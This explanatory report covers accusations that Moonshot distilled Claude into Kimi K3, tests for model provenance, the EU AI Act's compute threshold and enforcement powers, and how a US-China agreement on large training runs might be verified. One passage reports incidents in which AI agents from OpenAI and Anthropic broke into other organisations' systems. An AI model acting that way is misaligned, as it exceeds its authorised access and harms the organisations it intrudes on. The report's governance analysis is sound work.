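Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The government might have learned about the platform from an informant or intercepted messages, which in principle could also show things that Anthropic's logs cannot, such as which data Moonshot used to train K3. But Anthropic says that it shares its findings with the authorities, so the government may simply have been repeating what Anthropic had told it. Without any published evidence, outsiders can't tell whether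 the two accusations are independent.

The chip allegation is a separate matter. Moonshot could have distilled Claude using legally obtained chips, or trained K3 on smuggled chips without using any of Claude's outputs. A rough calculation shows that K3's size does not help to settle it. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so at least 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 50 billion, are active for any one token. If Moonshot pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, the operation count would be at least:

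**6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

At 30 percent utilisation, about 4,000 H100e could do this in a month using 8-bit numbers. Reinforcement learning and experiments would add to the total, perhaps a lot. Moonshot could still have found that much capacity among the chips already in China, or it could equally have used a cluster in Thailand.

Proof that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand would not by itself show a violation either, because export controls have let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad that they are not allowed to own. A violation would depend on who controlled the chips and on what terms. The best evidence would be the data centre's contracts and account records, and Nvidia's record of who bought the hardware.

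### Why weight comparisons miss distillation

Moonshot later released K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now examine the model. Researchers have developed several model provenance tests, which check whether one model derives from another, and the most reliable ones compare weights. Further training changes most of a model's parameters only slightly, so the new weights stay close to the originals.

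*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test with a known false positive rate. It relies on the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If a developer swapped two units along with all of their connections, the model would behave exactly as before. Two models that started from separate random weights have no reason to keep similar units in the same positions, whereas a model and its fine-tuned copy do. The test shuffles one model's units many times and counts how often a shuffled version matches the other model as well as the real one does:

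**p-value = (1 + shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + total shuffles)**

If none of 99 shuffles matches as well as the real order, the p-value is 1 percent, so unrelated models would give such a result at most 1 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat this version by reordering the units, so the researchers also built one that withstands such changes. They measured its false positive rate but cannot guarantee it.

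The guarantee holds whatever data the models were trained on, so training two models on the same web pages would not cause a false alarm. For the same reason, the test cannot detect distillation. A company that distils Claude through an API receives only text, which it uses to train a model that started from its own random weights. K3 would pass as independent even if Claude had generated every example in its post-training data. Only Anthropic could run the comparison, because Claude's weights are secret. Nobody has accused Moonshot of stealing them.

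### Fingerprints in a model's outputs

Tests based on outputs are more relevant to distillation but less certain. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives two models the same prompts and measures how often they choose the same next token. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, the test classifies one as derived from the other. On two collections totaling over 600 models, it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of those it flagged were derived. These error rates may not apply to K3, because the models tested had at most 4 billion parameters and the derived ones were built from a parent's weights rather than trained on its outputs.

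Models also have recognisable writing styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots, including Claude, had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the classifier assigns every text to one of those five models, whatever its source. If it assigned most of K3's answers to Claude, that would show only that K3 writes more like Claude than like the other four.

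*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the "teacher" model whose outputs had been used to train a smaller one. Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but the smaller models did pick up their teachers' grammatical patterns. The researchers knew the possible teachers and had distilled the smaller models themselves. K3 is a much harder case because it may have learned from several models as well as from people.

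The greatest difficulty is finding fair comparison models, which a tester needs to calculate a false positive rate. They should resemble K3 but not have been deliberately trained on Claude's outputs. The web now contains a lot of text written by Claude, in code repositories, articles and posted conversations, so almost any recent model has probably learned from some of it. This exposure could make a model's text resemble Claude's in much the same way as deliberate training would.

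For this reason, a model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence. Users noticed Kimi K2.5 doing so in January 2026, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign that Moonshot trained it on data from Anthropic. That may be right, but K2.5 could also have picked up the name from web text, as Z.ai's GLM-5 may have. A company that distilled Claude carefully would probably delete such statements from the data, so their absence would also be weak evidence.

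If Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude, as alleged in September, a customer who thought Kimi sounded like Claude may have been talking to Claude. Fingerprints and benchmark scores taken from Moonshot's own service could therefore be misleading. Researchers can avoid this by running the released weights on their own computers.

### What independent tests of K3 have found

Independent testers have mostly measured K3's capabilities, and there appears to be no published provenance test of it. The Decoder reports that a British test found K3 far behind the leading models in cybersecurity and that it is similarly weak in mathematics, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. A model that learned coding from Claude's transcripts might well be strong in coding and weak in subjects the transcripts did not cover. But the scores would fit about equally well if Moonshot had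 focused its own post-training on coding, and the company says it concentrates on coding, finance, law and scientific research.

Moonshot's technical report describes how the model was trained, and outsiders can compare that description with the accusation. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the release, summarises the procedure. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning to create nine specialised versions, each for a particular combination of subject area and effort level, and distilled these teachers into one model. In this "on-policy" kind of distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token. That normally requires the teacher's probabilities, which Moonshot has for its own models but could not get from Claude's replies, so the report's use of the word "distillation" is not an admission that Moonshot trained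 on Claude's output.

Claude's answers could most easily have entered K3's training at the earlier stage, when Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, because this stage requires only text. Moonshot released the weights without those examples. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a company can release a model's weights and still leave its data and development history opaque.

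### What would settle it

Anthropic has a strong case that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs. It reported Moonshot's campaign five months before the dispute over K3 began and described how it traced the accounts, and its later count covers the months just before and after K3's release. It also describes extraction of Claude's reasoning, which is valuable for training but of little use for answering customers. If the logs are as Anthropic describes them, Moonshot probably trained some version of Kimi on Claude's outputs.

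Moonshot's best argument is about how much distillation contributed to K3. The model has an original architecture, which outsiders can inspect, and several experts think distillation alone could not have produced its level of performance. The timing also supports Moonshot's case with regard to Fable. But these points mainly rebut the charge that K3 is a copy of Claude. Moonshot could still have taken some of its post-training data from a competitor, even with an original design and a long training run of its own.

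Anthropic may be able to test this claim better than any outsider could. It has the replies it sent to the accounts it attributes to Moonshot, and it can use K3's public weights to calculate the probability K3 assigns to each one. Because Claude's replies vary at random, Anthropic could compare each original reply with a new one from the same Claude model to the same prompt. If Moonshot never trained K3 on the original replies, K3 should assign them the higher probability only about half the time. Publishers lack this kind of matched comparison when they test whether a model was trained on their articles. With 10,000 unrelated prompts, chance would rarely move the result more than one percentage point from 50 percent, so a result of 55 percent would be very strong evidence that K3 was trained on the replies.

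Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions such a test. The test could find nothing if Moonshot had heavily rewritten the replies before training on them, so a negative result would not clear the company. A positive result would be more convincing if Anthropic gave the replies to a neutral laboratory that could repeat the calculation.

Moonshot could offer more direct evidence by letting an inspector search K3's post-training data for the replies in Anthropic's logs. The inspector would still have to confirm that the data was complete. To measure how much Claude's outputs affected K3, Moonshot would have to repeat the post-training without them and compare the two models, and only Moonshot has the data and software to do that.

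## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and what a regulator can check

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see. It exercises this power through its AI Office. Some of a developer's duties under the Act depend on training compute, so the Commission has a practical reason to find out how much a model used.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules apply wherever the company is based.

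The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the threshold. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers allocate computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. In the notification, the provider reports the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

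### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Counts | Does not need to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
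| Training any earlier weights that the model reuses | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |

The list does not mention the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule would seem to cover them.

An outsider could estimate the main training run well and still get the legal total badly wrong. In the earlier example, a model with 200 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one. That compute counts towards the smaller model's total unless the text is public. If those tokens were only the best tenth of what the larger model wrote, it must have written 50 trillion:

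**2 × 200 billion × 50 trillion = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The smaller model would be over the threshold before its own training began, and the discarded text would leave no trace in its weights.

The compute counted under the Act can be much smaller than the compute a distilled model benefited from. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the compute used to generate those answers would count towards K3's total, but the far larger amount Anthropic used to train Claude would not.

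### How providers may calculate it

Providers can use either of the two standard formulas, or any other method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They should also document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, even if it uses low-precision 8-bit numbers.

The European Commission offers 6 × total parameters × training tokens as an approximation of training compute for some dense models. Using this formula on a mixture-of-experts model can put it on the wrong side of the threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, counting all 671 billion parameters gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold, but counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below it.

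The 30 percent margin is small compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates, but it still matters close to the threshold. A provider that honestly reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as:

**9.0 × 10²⁴ × 1.3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Some real models are about this close to the threshold. Meituan's own figures for LongCat 2.0 give 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining alone, so Meituan would probably have to notify the Commission if it put the model on the EU market. For Kimi K3, the rough minimum calculated earlier was 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and outsiders don't know whether post-training and synthetic data pushed the total over the threshold.

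### What the AI Office can do without the provider

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without a compute figure, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission's published questions and answers list capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

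Several of these are much easier to observe from outside than training compute. For example, Epoch's interval for GPT-5's training compute extends below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's test scores were among the best at its release. The Commission could have made a strong case for designating it based on its capabilities, however much compute OpenAI had used to train it.

Compute still affects when the duties begin. If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider. If a model passed the compute threshold and its provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from when the model met the legal condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider.

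The AI Office can also receive evidence from people who know more than outside researchers do. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider with the European Commission. People who work with a provider can report violations through a separate whistleblower tool. PPC Land describes this tool as the only one of the three reporting routes that allows anonymity. A whistleblower might know the compute figure, which customer complaints are unlikely to contain.

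### What it can compel

All of the Commission's main powers over these providers are in force as of December 2026. The table shows how each could help answer a question about compute.

| Power | In force since | Use in checking compute |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a model | 2 August 2025 | Avoids the question, because other criteria are enough |
| Demand documents and information | 2 August 2026 | Can produce the provider's records of chips, time and tokens |
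| Evaluate a model | 2 August 2026 | Can confirm the number of parameters |
| Require changes, or restrict or recall a model | 2 August 2026 | None directly |
| Impose fines | 2 August 2026 | Punishes false or incomplete answers |

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure to evaluate it, even beyond the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and make the provider switch off any logging of their work.

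Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these evaluators often receive limited information that they cannot verify. Two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even full access to a finished model would not reveal its training compute, because the weights do not record the number of training tokens. The developer may also have trained the model on different infrastructure from the one that hosts it. To check a compute figure, the Commission would therefore rely mostly on documents supplied by the provider.

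The threat of a fine is the main safeguard against false documents. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined if they break the rules, refuse access to a model, or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or negligently. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a maximum of 1 percent for failing to answer requests, but the official text does not include this lower limit.

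The Commission can request documents as part of routine supervision, but to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Two estimates compared with the threshold

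Suppose outside researchers estimate the training compute of two models, and each estimate has a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of 3 either way. The last column gives probabilities, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Central estimate | 90 percent interval | Chance that the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | About 99 percent |
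| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ | About 73 percent |

It is legal to train a model above the threshold, but a provider that fails to notify the Commission breaks the rules. Neither estimate is therefore evidence of a violation by itself. The AI Office can compare the estimates with its records of which providers have notified it.

If the provider of the larger model had not notified the Commission, or had reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would conflict with the researchers' whole interval. The conflict would justify an inquiry but not a fine, because the researchers could have made a mistake that their interval does not allow for, such as assuming that a mixture of experts was dense. The provider could show such a mistake from its records in a few days.

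An estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is consistent with a provider that accurately reports 9 × 10²⁴ and with one that used 3 × 10²⁵ and hid it. The AI Office might still ask the provider, since the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold, but it could not use the estimate to judge whether the answer was true. For that, it would need the provider's records or other independent evidence.

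With a factor-of-3 margin, the central estimate has to be above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole interval to be above the EU threshold. With the factor of 31 that Epoch AI uses for speculative estimates, it has to be above 3.1 × 10²⁶. Epoch's figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, is well below that. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this estimate alone implies about an 18 percent chance that GPT-5 was below the EU threshold.

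A different legal threshold would change which estimates are useful. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the US government revoked the order in January 2025. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is clearly above the EU's threshold, would have been inconclusive under the US order because its interval includes 10²⁶.

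### Self-reported figures and the case for outside evidence

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) examined the EU's rules, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach. It found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. The Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect four months later, do little to change this because they let the Commission demand a developer's records but not measure a training run as it happens.

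Records can still be hard to fake. A developer that understated its compute would have to make its chip rental bills, training logs and token counts agree, and every employee who knew the real figure could report it. If the developer rents its hardware, the cloud company also has records of those bills, as Ansari notes. But the Commission might see only the developer's copy, because its power to demand documents is aimed at model providers. A developer that owns its chips may have no outside supplier with comparable records.

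These powers also make imperfect outside evidence more useful. If the AI Office uses a rough estimate to choose which provider to question, a mistake creates some paperwork, and the Commission must keep the company's trade secrets confidential. The requested documents then provide a second, largely independent check on the estimate, which outsiders usually lack.

Choosing whom to question matters because the AI Office has few staff for this work. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from about 30 by the start of 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. Even more models would exceed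 the EU's lower threshold.

Outside estimates of training compute don't cover every model. Of the 70 notable base models of 2023 in Epoch's data, 26 had no compute figure, and most of the leading American models now lack one too. Models that companies have never announced are not in the data.

A capable model could also fall below the threshold even if its compute figure is accurate. Ansari points out that a developer can train a model with less compute and let it use more on each answer. In his example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission would then have to designate the model based on its capabilities, which it could investigate by testing.

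### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models met the criteria received extra questions about the additional duties.

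Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office.

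In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed further requests for information. Euronews linked these requests to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the two companies had voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

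None of these accounts mentions a dispute over a reported compute figure. The requests are not public, so the AI Office may have asked about compute without anyone reporting it. But its known priorities have been security, agent behaviour and copyright, and no public case has tested whether it can catch a false compute figure.

### The public summary of training data

The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. This duty also covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unlike a compute notification, the summary is public, so outsiders can compare it with what they learn from the model.

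Outsiders can sometimes show that a provider's summary of its training data is wrong. If a provider said that it had used no books and researchers recovered most of a novel from its model, that would be evidence against the claim, though the text could have come from copies on ordinary websites. A tokenizer might cast doubt on a claim that nearly all of the data was in English. Less specific summaries are harder to contradict. For example, recovering a particular novel is consistent with a summary that lists only "books".

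Outsiders cannot confirm that a summary is complete, because no test can show that a text was absent from the training data. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission also accepts gaps where the provider no longer has the information or could retrieve it only with disproportionate effort, as long as the provider says so and justifies it.

A regulator can see that a summary is missing or nearly empty without a technical test. Euractiv reports that many developers had published little or no information by August 2026, and that the Commission contacted those that had not published the required form. If they ignore its formal requests, the Commission can fine them for that alone, without proving what was in their data.

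## An undeclared training run under a US-China agreement

The European Commission can order a company to hand over its records and fine it for false answers. Neither the United States nor China has such power over developers in the other country. If the two countries agreed to restrict large training runs, each would have to judge the other's compliance from outside or persuade the other to accept inspections.

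In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a deliberately demanding US-China agreement. Each country would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Either country could still train larger models, provided it told the other first.

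Daley does not say how high the threshold should be. One candidate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the reporting order that the US government revoked in 2025.

### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China have no agreement that requires them to declare training runs. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described the proposal as a way to communicate, not a treaty, and that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks.

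Within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Neither mentions inspections or limits on training. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident channel also relies on each country to report its own incidents, and a secret training run that went as planned would not count as an incident.

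Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes no limit on training and no means of verification. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use a model, so even complete knowledge of the model's training would not show whether a country was complying.

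*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends using the talks to exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and advises against anything like an arms-control deal.

Daley's agreement also assumes that both countries want to warn each other. This is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to take part. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, and he wants US developers to keep their lead. Asked whether the US would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Verification could help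 with it, but would not give the leading country a reason to sign.

### Which method could detect which violation

A country could break Daley's agreement by training a model at a data centre the other side does not know about, doing a forbidden run at a known data centre, or spreading one run over several sites.

The table applies the five unilateral methods that Wasil and colleagues describe to each of these violations.

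| Method | Undeclared data centre | Forbidden run at a known site | Run spread over several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Can reveal large sites, especially during construction | Shows whether the site is operating | Almost nothing |
| Energy monitoring | Can reveal unexplained demand | Gives an upper limit on the computing done | Gives an upper limit for each site |
| Customs data | Can show that chips are missing, but not where they are | Nothing | Nothing |
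| Financial intelligence | Can reveal unexplained purchases | Very little | Possibly payments that connect the sites |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly the location | Possibly the run itself | Possibly the whole plan |

Four of the five methods are mainly useful for finding infrastructure. Only whistleblowers could plausibly provide direct evidence of all three violations, but no one can count on one coming forward when needed.

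### Finding an undeclared data centre

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to check what countries have told it and to plan its inspections. Private groups do similar work, such as the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. These are good precedents for watching a known location, but weaker ones for finding an unknown one. The IAEA can also follow up a suspicious image with a visit, so it doesn't have to rely on the image alone.

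Optimists argue that a frontier training run is too big to hide. A gigawatt data centre needs thousands of construction workers, hundreds of cooling units, enough power for a large city, and suppliers for all of it. A government would have to keep all these people and companies quiet, and any of the five methods might detect a mistake. Daley agrees that a large run is a fairly visible industrial event, and adds that it can leave evidence before the model is finished.

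This argument is strong for gigawatt sites, but a forbidden run might not need a site that large. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a run, using 8-bit numbers at 30 percent utilisation. The largest cluster is about the size of Colossus 2 in October 2026.

| Size of the run | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
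|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 months | 20 days | 1.3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 years | 6 months | 13 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 53 years | 5 years | 4 months |

How easily a country could hide a violation therefore depends heavily on the threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, monitors would have to rule out clusters that outsiders may not be able to find. At 10²⁸, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would take so long to finish the run that a violator would almost certainly want a much larger site, and the optimists are probably right that outsiders would detect it. But 10²⁸ is 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a run several times larger than Grok 4's would fall below the threshold and trigger no warning.

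The power a cluster needs also depends on its chips. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100e of capacity, so 100,000 H100e would need about 85 megawatts. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so the same capacity there would need about 210 megawatts. As long as China relies on less efficient chips, its hidden clusters would have to be larger and hotter than American ones of the same capacity.

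### Following chips and money

Monitors could also track advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make. If monitors knew where every chip was, they would not need to search for secret data centres, which could be almost anywhere.

Checking customs data is the part of this that a government can do alone. It would look for imports of chips or servers far beyond what a region's declared data centres need. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks the buyers of exported defence equipment before and after shipment. It isn't a very close match, because those buyers have applied for a licence and know that officials may check on them. Customs data also doesn't cover chips that never cross a border, such as the 1.5 million that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

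For chips already sold, the totals are too uncertain to expose one hidden cluster. Depending on the estimate of smuggling, China had between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. The difference of 1.3 million would be enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000 H100e. Chinese monitors would have to account for a much larger stock in the United States, which has received about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. If that is about 14 million H100e, a cluster of 100,000 would be 0.7 percent of the American total, compared with about 5 percent of China's, so an error of even 1 percent in the American total could hide it.

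Governments can also use financial intelligence to look for the same purchases in bank records. In the United States, banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities made several arrests and seized more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. This could work when the money passes through banks that cooperate with the monitoring country. It would tell the United States much less about a Chinese company that pays Huawei through a Chinese bank, and China would have the same difficulty monitoring American companies. Buyers can also disguise who they are.

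### Detecting a forbidden run at a known site

Satellites can show that a known data centre is running, but not what it is computing. Measuring its electricity use would help somewhat. A government could get the figures from grid records, probably through espionage, or from its own sensors. Wasil and colleagues compare this to how economists used China's energy consumption to check its reported economic growth.

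Energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site has done. At full power and 30 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 40 gigawatt-hours of IT energy at Colossus 2 and about 98 at Horinger. A monitor who was wrong about the type of chip could therefore misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of about 2.5.

The more serious difficulty is that permitted work uses electricity too, so the meter readings would be the same if Huawei had spent those 24 days serving customers. Horinger's three active buildings would use almost 1,500 gigawatt-hours in a year at full power, and the forbidden run would account for less than 7 percent of that.

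A whistleblower could settle the question directly. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, set up in 2010, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016, and the informants received $83 million.

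The comparison is encouraging for people who report to their own government under laws that protect them. But someone who told the US government about a secret Chinese training run, or the Chinese government about an American one, would risk prosecution as a spy, and a reward might not persuade many people to take that risk.

Numbers matter as well. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 3,000 people, the chance of at least one report is:

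**1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent**

With 200 people, the chance that at least one informs is 18 percent. If harsh secrecy rules cut each person's chance of informing to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance is 26 percent even with 3,000 people. These rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but they show why informants are more likely to reveal the construction of a huge site than a single training run. Thousands of people may help build a data centre, while far fewer need to know what a particular job on its chips is for.

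Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with employees, so that whistleblowers do not have to make contact secretly. These interviews would require the other country's consent.

### Adding up computing at several sites

If a developer divides a run among several sites, each may look too small to exceed the threshold, so monitors would have to combine records from all of them. Unilateral methods provide a separate upper limit for each site and rarely show which sites were used to train the same model. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, and points out that the agreement would have to define how to add up the parts.

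Some of the parts could be in other countries. Daley's agreement has only two members for simplicity, but a real one would need help from every country that hosts large numbers of chips. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced chips abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this, including at overseas data centres, and Bessent said that it had curtailed remote access. Monitors would have fewer foreign sites to include if the restrictions work, but any computing that companies rent by evading them will be harder to trace than when it was legal.

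### Combining the evidence

No single method is good enough, so Wasil and colleagues propose using several together, in the hope that each covers some of the others' gaps. They compare the result to slices of Swiss cheese. If each of the five methods had a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would detect it is:

**1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent**

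That is a big improvement on 30 percent, but the methods are unlikely to be fully independent. A government hiding a site would try to evade all five at once, and a measure that defeated one might defeat another. False alarms also add up. If each method wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites, the five together would flag almost 5 percent.

Somebody then has to investigate the alarms. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and its rival checks each one every month, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Over a year, that gives:

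**100 × 12 × 1 percent = 12 false alarms**

If the agreement allowed seven inspections a year, the rival could not investigate them all, and if it allowed three, most would stay unresolved.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over these numbers in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but they could also spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley emphasises that neither came from the science. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

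Science limited the argument, since instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, and evasion has drawbacks. But politicians could still choose which uncertainties to stress. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of the test ban argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion, and they treated any chance of success as reason to reject the treaty. Supporters replied that muffling was difficult and that a country caught trying it would face serious consequences. Both had a point, and better seismographs alone would not have settled which risk mattered more.

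A compute threshold would raise the same kind of dispute. Negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. An 83 percent chance of detection might be enough if the punishment were severe and one secret run brought only a small advantage, but far too low if a single run could give a country a lasting lead.

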